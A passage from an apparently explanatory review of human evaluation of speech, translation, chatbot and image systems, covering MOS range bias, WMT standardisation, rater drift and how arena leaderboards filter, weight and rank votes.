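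For the new tests, the researchers kept the best 93 systems by original score, then the best 46, 23 and 11. Each time they halved the number of systems, they doubled the number of clips from each, so every rater heard about 180 clips. Nobody took part in more than one of the new tests. The table covers the 11 systems that appeared in all five tests, except in the last column, which gives the largest loss by any system in that test.

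| Systems in the test | Raters | Ratings per system | Best 11: Spearman's rho with the original | Best 11: significant pairs (of 55) | Largest loss in MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 0.83 | 11 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 0.68 | 17 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.63 | 25 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 0.31 | 25 | 1.28 |

The rank correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.31, but the original test had established little of a ranking, since only two of the 55 pairs of systems differed significantly. Both pairs kept their order and their significance in the new tests. All the systems that swapped places were ones that the original test had failed to separate, so the narrow tests supplied an order that the broad test had not established. The correlations are also very imprecise, with approximate 95% confidence intervals of 0.46 to 0.95 for the 93-system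 test and −0.36 to 0.77 for the 11-system test.

Raters used more of the scale when they heard only the best 11 systems. None of these systems had received a 1 in the original test, but raters now gave many 1s. High scores were still more common than low ones, so raters kept some sense of absolute quality, which corresponds to a λ above 0 but well below 1 in the model.

The rise from 2 to 25 significant pairs fits this account. Extra ratings can't explain all of it, because the 93-system test found 11 significant pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original. The statistics may also have contributed. Cooper and Yamagishi corrected for multiple comparisons, and the number of pairs falls from 17,391 with 187 systems to 55 with 11. If they set the threshold by the number of pairs in the whole test, it was much stricter in the original test. In the smallest test, the 384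 ratings per system also came from only 24 people, and the significance test treated the ratings as independent.

The raters also changed along with the range, which is a more serious complication. Japanese raters had scored the original 187 systems, while native English speakers scored the systems in all the new tests. The model predicts that a system near the bottom of a narrowed set will lose the most points. But the system that lost 1.05 points in the 93-system test was entry E from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, which had ranked about 20th in the original test, well above the middle of the new set. The largest loss also hardly grew as the range narrowed from 93 systems to 11.

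Entry G from the same contest lost the 1.28 points in the smallest test, where it became the worst synthesiser. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that its original ranking may have been unreliable. But in *Continual Subjective Evaluation Method of Speech by Merging Sort-based Preference Tests* (Yasuda, Yamagishi and Toda, 2025), Japanese raters later chose between pairs of clips from the best 60 systems, and entry G rose from 11th place to seventh and entry E from 20th to 12th. The third system with a very large loss, entry L, also came from the 2011 contest. Native speakers may have heard faults in these English voices that Japanese raters missed or didn't mind.

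Comparing two of the new tests avoids this problem, because native English speakers rated both. Entry G lost 0.89 points in the 23-system test and 1.28 in the 11-system test. The difference of 0.39 points is a better estimate of how narrowing the range affected this system than 1.28 is, although it covers only the last halving.

### Old voices in new company

The 2021 study, which produced the original scores for all 187 systems, also tested whether old rankings last. Contest organisers had kept the clips and results, some more than a decade old, so Cooper and Yamagishi could compare each system's new score with its score from the contest. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* found rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between the old and new results within each contest, although the absolute scores shifted considerably.

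These rankings held when the date and the raters' first language changed and well over 100 other systems were added. Because everything changed at once, the study can't show which change moved the scores, but together the changes weren't enough to reorder a typical contest. A typical contest includes both good and bad systems, which makes a high rank correlation easier to reach, and in the same data nearly all the best 11 systems were statistically tied.

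*Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) took the best representative of each older synthesis technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge and added four modern neural systems. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, the three older systems kept their order, but two that had differed significantly in 2013 no longer did. Adding strong systems had pushed the older systems' scores together at the lower end of the scale, the reverse of what happened when Cooper and Yamagishi removed weak systems.

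That experiment still could not separate the effect of nine years passing from the effect of a new comparison set. The same three researchers therefore ran four experiments, published as *The Limits of the Mean Opinion Score for Speech Synthesis Evaluation* (2024). They repeated the 2013 test and also examined how scores change when weaker systems are removed and modern ones added. Scores changed only slightly in the plain repeat, but even small changes could alter the conclusions about systems in the middle of the ranking. The presence of weaker or stronger systems clearly affected the scores. ADAPT, the Irish research centre where two of the three researchers work, also reports this effect in its announcement *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*.

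The plain repeat did not produce much lower scores, as it should have if a decade of better synthetic voices had raised everyone's standards. The full-point loss therefore came mainly from the modern systems in the same test. This result comes from one contest and may not hold for chatbots or images, where most raters had little experience of good systems until recently.

ADAPT recommends using MUSHRA until something better exists. Presenting several systems together does make small differences easier to hear. But the older experiment with fixed anchors gives reason to doubt that MUSHRA scores can be compared across tests that include different systems.

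### Why Tacotron 2 seems to have got worse

Published scores for Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser from Google, fell from 4.53 to 4.20 and then to 3.01 within about five years. Cooper and Yamagishi use the case to warn about range-equalizing bias. As newer systems improve, researchers compare Tacotron 2 with stronger ones, and its score may fall even though it hasn't changed. Cooper and Yamagishi add that the three scores aren't really comparable, and the original papers show that many other things differed too.

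Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) reported the score of 4.53 in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*. They trained the system on 24.6 hours of speech by one professional speaker and tested it on 100 sentences from the same collection. At least eight raters scored each clip in half-point steps. The human recordings scored 4.58.

Tacotron 2 scored lower on other sentences, with 4.35 on 100 sentences from another paper and 4.15 on 37 news headlines, where unfamiliar names caused pronunciation errors. Changing the text alone, from the original sentences to the headlines, therefore lowered the score by 0.38 points, slightly more than the fall from 4.53 to 4.20 that a reader might attribute to the passage of time. It also cut Tacotron 2's lead over an older Google system from 0.19 points to 0.01.

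Shen and colleagues tested each system separately, so no rater compared Tacotron 2 with a rival during its test. The average scores ranged from 3.49 for an old commercial system to 4.53 for Tacotron 2. If raters had judged only by what they heard in one test, every system would have scored near the middle of the scale, so they evidently brought some standard with them, perhaps from other tests on the same platform.

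Later papers often tested a different system under the same name. *Flowtron* (2020), which introduced a rival synthesiser, reported 3.52 for its own version of Tacotron 2. Its developers had trained this version on different recordings and asked raters about pleasantness rather than naturalness. Raters scored 30 sentences, giving each system about 250 scores. Cooper and colleagues warn that how much raters like a speaker's voice can also affect their scores for naturalness.

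The table in *Flowtron* also lists a score of 4.27 for real speech, taken from an earlier paper. Its raters did not hear the real speech and the synthetic voices in the same test, so the gap of 0.61 points between real speech and Flowtron has no clear meaning. The scores for Flowtron and Tacotron 2 come from the same test and can be compared fairly, but Flowtron's lead of 0.14 points is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.24.

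Later papers can repeat a score outside the test that produced it. *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2025) lists a MOS of 3.521 for Tacotron 2, the same figure as in *Flowtron*, and describes its scores as ratings of naturalness. It warns readers to treat the scores as approximate and notes that the original Tacotron 2 paper reported 4.53.

Reporting a system's distance from a human recording in the same test would help, because it removes any shift that affects all scores equally, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the distance also depends on the raters and the instructions. In Chiang and colleagues' naturalness tests, which all used the same clips, Tacotron 2 scored between 0.13 and 1.12 points below the human reader.

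### How standardised scores depend on the other systems

In machine translation, the other systems can affect a score even if no rater stretches the scale. WMT's standardised scores correct for leniency by subtracting each rater's mean, but that mean also depends on which translations the rater received. Before the division by the standard deviation, the adjusted score is

quality of this output − average quality of everything this rater judged + noise

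Rater leniency no longer affects a system's result, but the quality of the other translations does. This does no harm if every system appears beside equally good rivals. Otherwise, systems do better when their rivals are weaker.

Knowles illustrates this with a rater who judges four sentences. If the scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 becomes 0 after standardising. If they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the same 50 becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether the rater in the last case was lenient or received better translations.

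WMT had adopted scores from 0 to 100 partly to avoid this kind of problem. Under its earlier five-way rankings, a system tended to rank lower if it often appeared beside a human translation and higher if it often appeared beside a poor one. As long as raters judged isolated sentences, nearly every batch included all the systems, so each system was judged alongside roughly the same others. When WMT later began to show sentences in the context of their documents, a batch of about 100 sentences was too small to include a document from every system.

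In the 2019 English–Lithuanian data, the system that appeared in the most batches was in 51, and it shared only 23 to 31 of them with any particular rival. One of WMT's two main rating platforms identified batches rather than people, so WMT standardised the scores within each batch.

Knowles recalculated the 2018–2020 rankings after removing some of the systems. If standardising corrected only for leniency, the remaining systems would keep their order. The table shows the number of language pairs in which at least two of them changed places.

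| What Knowles removed | Isolated sentences (21 language pairs) | Sentences in documents (25 language pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 | 18 |
| The lowest-ranked system | 4 | 18 |
| The highest-ranked system | 0 | 17 |

Removing a system also removes data, and having less data could itself make a ranking less stable. Knowles therefore ran a second simulation that kept every rating but divided the human translations' raw scores by a number between 1.25 and 10, as if a worse system had replaced them. The rankings from document tests again changed more often.

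In the 2020 English–German results, AFRL ranked above PROMT_NMT, but not significantly. Knowles then divided the scores of the human translations by several factors, leaving both systems' ratings unchanged. Dividing by 1.25 or 1.5 made AFRL's lead significant. Dividing by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly ahead, and dividing by 4 or 10 left it ahead, but not significantly.

VolcTrans, the Chinese–English winner that year, had significantly outperformed all its rivals in the official results, but it too lost first place as the human scores fell. It ranked only fifth on raw scores, so its win may have depended on which translations its raters received. The raw scores can't settle this, because they aren't corrected for differences in how lenient the raters were.

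Most of the changes Knowles found were small, such as two adjacent systems swapping ranks or two groups of tied systems merging. They can't make a poor system look excellent. But researchers also use the standardised scores to decide which automatic metrics work best, and for that purpose even a change within a tied group matters.

Knowles's simplest proposal is to judge all systems on the same documents. A stronger measure would be to put every system's version of a document in the same batch, because standardising would then subtract the same average from all of them. This would require longer batches or fewer documents per batch, and raters may tire of reading the same story a dozen times. Evaluators could also give all raters a shared calibration set, a form of anchoring, and estimate each rater's leniency from that set alone. This works only if raters score the calibration set the same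 way they score the rest.

### When the raters change

Speech ratings hardly drifted in tests repeated within about a year, such as the Google tests that Camp and colleagues reran and Cisco's codec tests. Together with the repeat of the 2013 Blizzard test, these results suggest that people's standards for speech change slowly when the systems in the test stay the same.

The quality of work on a crowd platform can change much faster. Karpinska and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers scored the same human-written stories 0.25 points lower on one of three days, though part of the drop could be due to chance, since different workers rated the stories each day.

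If raters gradually become less careful, researchers might wrongly conclude that the systems have converged. Careless ratings shrink all the measured gaps between systems, so a later test finds fewer significant differences even if the systems are as far apart as before. Including two old systems with a well-established gap would help researchers check for this. If that gap has also shrunk, the raters are a likely cause, although strong new systems can also bring the old systems' ratings closer together.

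Workers who use language models pose a different risk. A person paid to compare two summaries can paste both into a chatbot and submit its choice. Unlike random clicking, this adds a consistent preference to the results. If a share q of the votes comes from a language model, then

A's share of votes = (1 − q) × share among people + q × share in the model's choices

If people choose A 48% of the time and the model chooses it 70% of the time, A wins the test when the model supplies more than about 9% of the votes. Collecting more votes from the same platform would only make the wrong result look more certain.

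Ordinary screening may not catch this, because a choice between two buttons leaves no writing to inspect, and a language model can easily follow a written attention check that tells the rater which answer to select. Listening tests are harder to give to a model, although a worker could send the clips to one that accepts audio.

Successful repeats wouldn't prove that the raters were human either. In the ReproNLP study of errors in scientific definitions, language models' judgments supported the original ranking and the new human raters' judgments did not. If those raters had secretly used the same models, the repeat would have looked more successful. Two studies can agree because their raters relied on similar software, and their agreement is then weak evidence of what people prefer.

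These risks grow with the time between studies, because workers come and go and the models they can use keep changing. Arenas have a related problem because their voters and the requests they type change from month to month.

### Merging rankings from separate tests

A rater who only chooses between two clips has no rating scale to adjust to the range of systems in the test. In principle, the choice between A and B should not depend on which other systems are included, so researchers can combine choices from separate tests into one ranking. Yasuda and colleagues tried this with the 60 best systems from Cooper and Yamagishi's original test, nine of which were human recordings. They wanted to be able to add new systems every year without retesting all the old ones.

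Sixty systems make 1,770 pairs, too many to test in full. The researchers borrowed sorting methods from computer science, which place a list in order by comparing only some of its members:

1. They split the systems into two sets of 30. For the first set, they took one system at a time and compared it with its neighbours until it reached its place. This took 70 pairs.
2. They divided the second set into small groups, sorted those, and combined them step by step, which took 89 pairs. With the votes left over, they began to merge the two sets from the top, using nine more.
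3. They merged the rest by repeatedly comparing the leading systems left in each set. This took 48 pairs.

The full ranking was based on 65,460 choices across 216 pairs. The sorting methods concentrated the votes on systems of similar quality, where votes are most useful, and some pairs received more than 500. The ranking correlated with the original MOS ranking at a Spearman's rho of 0.94 and a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so about one pair in ten is ordered differently in the two rankings. Most of the reordering was in places 10 to 30 and 40 to 60, where the original scores were close together.

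The agreement isn't entirely independent evidence, because the researchers used the MOS ranking as the starting order. In the first experiment, a system could move far from its starting place only by winning a series of comparisons against its neighbours, so errors in the MOS ranking may have survived.

The ranking from 1 to 60 is also less certain than it looks. Only 98 of the 216 pairs differed significantly. The method named a winner once the remaining uncertainty fell below a tolerance of 8.77 percentage points, which took at most 240 votes. A declared winner might therefore have a true share of only 41%, which would put it about 62 points behind the loser on an arena's scale. A smaller tolerance would reduce this error, but halving it would quadruple the maximum number of votes per pair.

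The other 1,554 pairs were never compared, and their order can be inferred only if preferences are consistent. If preferences are circular, the final order depends on which pairs the software chose. A wrong decision early in a merge can also misplace several systems, since later comparisons build on it.

Some of the direct comparisons were awkward too, because the two systems came from different contests and had no sentences in common. Raters heard a different sentence from each system, so they may have preferred the sentence or the speaker rather than the synthesiser. A new contest can avoid this by having all its entrants synthesise some of the old sentences, but an abandoned system from 2008 can't be used to synthesise new ones.

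Researchers can also extract preferences from old ratings. If one rater gave A a 4 and B a 3 in the same test, that counts as a vote for A. Stretching the scale would change both scores but not their order. *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper, 2025) reviews attempts to train automatic quality predictors on such votes. The votes were more robust to range-equalizing bias than ordinary scores and let researchers combine several datasets. But a rater who gave two good systems a 4 in a broad test provides no vote between them, and researchers usually most want to know the order of the good systems.

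Both approaches correct for a change in the comparison set but not for a change in the raters. Yasuda and colleagues recruited Japanese crowd workers for all three experiments and asked the same question each time, so their result shows that a ranking can be built from separate sets of systems but does not yet show that it can be extended for years. If tastes or data quality change between rounds, each part of the merged ranking reflects that round's raters, and systems that were never compared again keep the places that earlier raters gave them.

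## Open arenas for chatbots and images

An arena routinely combines votes from different months into one ranking, and its operator controls far less than a laboratory does. Voters volunteer, write their own requests and leave when they like. The operator chooses which two systems answer, but the set of available systems changes as new ones are added and old ones removed. A system's rank can therefore change even when the system itself has not.

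### From one vote to the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, known for a time as LMArena, has been called Arena since January 2026. A vote there goes through six steps:

1. A visitor writes a request. The operator has no say in its subject or language.
2. Software picks two systems to answer. Under the site's current rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, at least one must be publicly available, and at least 20% of contests must involve only public systems. Public systems usually have equal chances of selection, but the operator can adjust them.
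3. The visitor votes before seeing the systems' names.
4. Filters discard some votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a limit on the most frequently repeated requests removes about 10% of votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the visitor tries to find out a system's name, which make up less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed voters whose choices look arbitrary.
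5. The remaining votes receive weights. Common contests count for less, so that the systems that appear most often don't dominate the result.
6. A Bradley-Terry regression turns the weighted votes into scores. A new system joins the leaderboard after at least 1,000 votes.

Changes in the public affect an arena's ratings through the requests and votes, and changes in the comparison set affect them through the choice of opponents. The operator can also change the filters, the weights and the regression. In May 2026, for example, Arena began to count votes from people who had come to chat with a single system. Since March, the site had been turning 10% of those chats into contests between two systems. These contests brought in longer and harder requests and more coding. Their votes also favoured the answer on the left and systems from the same company as the system that had written the earlier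 replies, so Arena added a term to the regression to correct each bias.

Some changes also affect old results. In October 2025, Arena tightened its definition of a coding request and applied the new definition to past votes. A coding ranking for an earlier month can therefore differ from the one visitors saw at the time.

### Why a score from one month can mean something else in another

The mix of languages in requests has changed a lot. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that languages other than English made up 23.9% of requests in April 2023 and 43.5% in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site opened a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

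Suppose that systems D and E are equally good, but D left the arena in April 2023 and E joined in January 2025. Both have faced only system C, and each beats it in 40% of English contests and 70% of contests in other languages. D wins 47.2% of its contests if 24% of requests are in other languages, and E wins 53.2% if that share is 44%. The Bradley-Terry model then puts E about 42 points ahead of D, although neither is better in any language. Reweighting the contests can't correct this, because D has no votes from 2025.

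A system's score depends on its opponents, even if the requests stay the same. Suppose voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, all three systems get the same score. If C's developer then enters a second version that performs exactly like the first, A has two opponents that usually beat it and B has only one. B moves about 35 points ahead of A, although voters still prefer A to B 60% of the time. Real preferences are probably less circular, but developers often enter several versions of a system.

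Retirement makes both problems worse, because a retired system keeps the score it earned from old requests and old opponents. Of the 243 public systems that *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined, 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests, while the official list of retired systems named only 47. The paper also describes a simulation in which four systems competed on two kinds of task, and the mix of tasks shifted halfway through. Retiring one system at that point produced a completely different ranking. However, the simulated systems had extreme strengths and weaknesses, with one beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation shows that retirement can reorder a leaderboard, but not how much this happens on the real site.

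### Voters became harder to please

Chatbot voters' standards changed over time, whereas speech raters' standards hardly changed when researchers repeated a test with the same clips. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only contests between systems with fixed versions, so that system updates couldn't explain a change in the votes.

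For the same pair of systems, the share of votes in which voters judged both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the period. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The order of the systems was much steadier. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger system's share changed by an estimated 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). The evidence for 2023 is weaker. In the first months, when there were few voters and few systems, the stronger system's share fell by as much as 9.4 points.

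The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.30 points a month even for single-turn English requests labeled easy, which suggests that harder requests don't fully explain the rise. The share also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, which suggests that a changing crowd doesn't fully explain it either. Later arrivals were harsher from their first recorded vote. However, several people can share an address, and the data contain no text, so the requests may have become harder in ways that the difficulty labels missed.

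Like extra ties, the drift can narrow the gaps between scores even when the ranking stays the same. Chen and colleagues counted "both are bad" as half a win for each system. Suppose 70% of the votes on a pair pick a winner, and the stronger system wins two thirds of these decisive votes. It leads by about 83 points. If voters become stricter and only 56% of votes are decisive, the lead falls to about 66 points, although the stronger system still wins two thirds of the decisive votes.

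The drift was similar across systems, so it can be corrected. For each of 18 systems, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from contests that did not involve that system. Subtracting this estimate cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the leader. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

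1. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. For each vote, they estimated how much its removal would change the gap between two systems.
3. They removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, fitted the model again, and checked whether the order had really changed.

Because of the final check, every reported reversal is real. However, the shortcut can miss a smaller set of votes that would have produced the same reversal.

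| Data | Removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

A vote's influence depends largely on how surprising it is. If a system's predicted chance of winning is 95%, a loss moves its score about 19 times as far as a win does. The two votes that changed Chatbot Arena's leader were both upsets in which one of the top two versions of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker chatbot.

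Removing two votes can change which system ranks first only if the top systems are nearly tied. Suppose a system has 2,000 votes and wins about 72% of its contests. Removing two surprising losses raises its score by less than one point, while the standard error of that score is nearly nine points. A lead that two votes can reverse is therefore too small, relative to the standard error, to be meaningful.

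The other tests support this reading. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes (about 575), the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the leader stayed first in every trial. When they excluded the second-placed chatbot, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. Excluding the second- to fifth-placed chatbots raised that number to 63. Basketball rankings are also fragile, even though game results don't depend on human preferences.

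A one-point lead for first place therefore means little, but the result gives little reason to distrust the order of systems that are far apart. Arena's practice of reporting a range of ranks for each system helps somewhat, since it took 29 votes to change the group tied for first place.

MT-bench used 80 carefully written questions, and most of its raters were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that these features made its ranking more robust. They may have, but MT-bench also compared only six chatbots, and its leader may have been further ahead. The percentages also exaggerate the contrast with Chatbot Arena, because most of Chatbot Arena's votes had no direct bearing on its top two chatbots. Its data cover 64 chatbots, according to *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), so an average chatbot took part in about 3% of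 the contests, compared with a third in MT-bench.

Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks.

### Length and formatting

Voters tend to like long answers with headings and lists, and a developer can train a system to write that way. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, responded with "style control". It adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry regression: length, headings, bold text and list items. The logarithm of A's odds of winning becomes

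u(A) − u(B) + β₁ × difference in length + β₂ × difference in headings + β₃ × difference in bold text + β₄ × difference in list items

The regression estimates the βs and the strengths together. It can separate them because the same two systems differ more in style on some requests than on others. Suppose A leads B by 20 points without style control, A's answers are usually one unit longer, and β₁ is 0.2. Length then accounts for 0.2 × 174, or about 35 points, so A trails B by about 15 points after controlling for length.

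In LMSYS's first comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose, while the smaller GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell.

People disagree about whether removing the effect of style makes the ranking better. If voters choose a long answer because it looks thorough, length is a confounder, and a ranking without its effect is a better guide to which chatbots give correct and useful answers. But a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and some people ask for detail because they want it, so in those cases removing the effect of style also removes part of the quality.

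The regression can't distinguish between these cases. A system may also write more about the subjects it answers best, in which case β₁ absorbs some of the effect of better content and the controlled score is too low. The four features also omit some things that might win votes without improving the content, such as flattery. The controlled score is best read as a prediction of who would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use will get its usual style along with its content, so the uncontrolled score may be more relevant to them.

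Arena doesn't control for style on every leaderboard. In August 2025, it returned to the standard Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. Point gaps on the search leaderboard therefore aren't comparable to gaps of the same size, such as 20 points, on a style-controlled one.

### Private tests and unequal sampling

*The Leaderboard Illusion* raised a different objection, that developers could test several anonymous variants of a system in the arena before a release and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own systems, and the company's complaints about its treatment led to the study.

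Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. If each score has a standard error s, the highest will on average exceed the true value by about 0.56s for two variants, 1.5s for ten and 2.0s for 27. With 3,000 votes per variant, s is roughly 6 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would score about 12 points too high on average.

In its reply, Arena gave a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It added that the excess disappears as new votes arrive, which is right for this part of the problem. Another 3,000 votes would roughly halve the excess.

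Fresh votes don't remove real differences between variants, though. If the variants' true arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above the average. Arena regards this as a benefit, since the tests help developers find their best system. The critics reply that a variant can suit arena voters without being better at anything else. Their simulation shows very large gains, but Arena fairly objects that the size of the gains depends on the spread of scores the critics chose.

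The researchers also ran a small experiment on the site. Two identical copies of a Cohere system scored 1069 and 1052, with four other systems between them. Judging by the published intervals, this 17-point difference is only slightly more than its standard error, so Arena was right to call it noise. This doesn't refute the critics, because a developer can exploit noise by publishing the higher score. Two different variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine systems between them, a gap of a little over twice its standard error.

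Arena also sampled systems unequally. Individual systems from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best systems more often to give visitors a better experience. More appearances make a score more precise, but not necessarily higher. They also give the developer more of the public's requests to learn from, which matters because requests recur. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

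To estimate the value of such data, the critics trained three versions of a small language model. On a test made from arena requests, the version trained without arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with a rival, and the version trained on 70% arena data won 49.9%. The 70% version did slightly worse on a general knowledge test. Arena points out that a language model judged the comparisons with the rival, so the win rates aren't arena scores. The experiment supports the claim that developers can tune a system to this kind of request, but it doesn't show how many points they would gain with human voters.

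Arena disputed its critics' claim that open systems accounted for only 8.8% of the arena and put the share at 40.9%, but this disagreement was mostly about definitions. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source systems. Adding the 29.7% for systems whose developers publish the weights but not everything else brings the critics' total to 38.5%.

A second arena can help show whether a system ranks well only because it suits the first arena's voters. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first both in HUMAINE and in Khalaf and colleagues' pooled analysis of LMArena's votes, so its strength in 2025 evidently didn't depend on one site's volunteers. This agreement covers only first place, however, and the sites compared different sets of systems.

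### The Llama 4 variant and the rules since

In April 2025, the arena entry for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be a version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the arena's operator wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator published more than 2,000 of the contests and promised to add the version that people could download. The votes were genuine, but readers could take them as evidence about the downloadable version, which the voters had never seen.

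A developer who puts a system on Arena before its public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the system if they differ, or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days.

Arena also changed how it labels early scores. In its reply to the critics, it had promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. The rule it adopted in September 2025 is broader, covering any system that a developer tested anonymously before release, but less definite, because the "preliminary" label stays until the system has "enough" fresh votes.

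Arena has not met its critics' two main demands, which were to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and to publish every result permanently. It still lets developers test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", shares those results only with the developer, and allows the developer to withdraw a variant during testing. Developers can still select the variant that arena voters like best, although the fresh votes should remove most of the luck from its score.

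Other details of the rules have changed within months. The 30 April version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a system receives before each request. It also mentioned extra appearances for new and leading systems. The current version mentions neither.

In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The model's June and August scores on those leaderboards therefore come from separate sets of votes, even though they appear under the same name.

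### Image and video arenas

Arena ranks image generators with the same kind of blind vote it uses for chatbots, but the requests and filters differ. In February 2026, it began filtering out vague image requests and added rankings for different kinds of picture. It also dropped the separate rankings for user-written and pre-written requests. Since October 2026, the image leaderboards have included contests from sessions in which an AI agent carries out a longer task. Requests in these sessions may well differ from those of someone who only wants a picture.

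The service that runs an image generator can also matter, so the generator's name does not always identify what voters judged. Arena lists versions of Seedream 4 separately when they run on different companies' servers. In August 2026, it replaced the scores for two versions of Cosmos3, which had run on an outside service, with scores from the developer's own service.

The video arenas' pool of voters has changed over time. The arenas began on the chat platform Discord, where several people could vote on the same pair of videos, including people who hadn't written the request. Arena counted only votes cast before the systems' names appeared, and published a separate ranking based on votes from the users who wrote the requests. It added votes from its website in January 2026, and by March only the user who wrote a request could vote.

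Prompt writers know what they had in mind, so they may care more about whether a video matches the request, while onlookers may care more about how good it looks. A system that makes beautiful videos but ignores instructions could fall in the ranking when voting shifts from onlookers to prompt writers, even if the system hasn't gotten worse. For the earlier period, the prompt writers' ranking is the closer match to the present one.

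## Protocols that make two studies comparable

Unlike an arena's operator, a team that runs its own evaluations can decide in advance what to keep the same across studies. It can't hold everything fixed, so it should base the design on the comparison it wants to make.

| Goal | Keep the same | Let vary | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare new systems with old ones | Inputs, question, page, and the raters who judge both | The systems | The gap between new and old systems within one test |
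| Compare two rater pools | Outputs, page, instructions, comparison set and, if possible, dates | The pool | Whether the gaps between systems differ between pools |
| Track one product over time | Inputs, page, recruitment rules, and saved outputs from an old version | The current version | The current version's lead over the old one |

### Comparing new systems with old ones

A laboratory that has published scores for several systems can add a new one without paying to rate all the old ones again. It can include two of the old systems in the new test as anchors and use their scores from both tests to convert the new results to the old scale.

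Suppose the anchors scored 3.0 and 4.2 in study 1 and 2.2 and 3.8 in study 2, where the new system scored 3.0. The anchors are 1.2 points apart in study 1 and 1.6 in study 2, so one point in study 2 is worth 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75 points, in study 1. The new system is 0.8 points above the lower anchor, so

converted score = 3.0 + 0.75 × (3.0 − 2.2) = 3.6

This conversion assumes that a single straight line relates the two scales. It also assumes that both groups of raters would put the systems in the same order, because a rising line preserves order. The anchors should span the range of the new systems. If each of the five scores in the calculation has an independent standard error of 0.1, the converted score of 3.6 has a standard error of about 0.12. A system that scored 4.6 in study 2, well above the better anchor, would convert to 4.8 with a standard error of about 0.21, and there would be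 no data to check whether the line continues that far.

MUSHRA tests are a good check on these assumptions because they all include anchors. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that MUSHRA scores depend on the quality of the other clips even when the anchors stay constant. A linear correction could remove this effect if the scores stretched evenly, but they may not. Balyka and Zielinski tested more than 120 untrained listeners on two heavily skewed mixes of good and bad clips and found that the mix distorted the scale non-linearly.

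Differences between laboratories can also depend on the type of distortion. *ODAQ* (2024), a public collection of degraded audio clips, includes MUSHRA scores from Germany and the United States. The American raters scored the anchors, which are muffled copies of the original, about 6 to 12 points higher than the German raters did. This difference shrank as quality rose, a pattern that a linear adjustment could correct. But the two laboratories agreed almost perfectly at every quality level on clips with holes in their frequency spectrum, so lowering the American scores until the anchors matched would create a disagreement about those clips.

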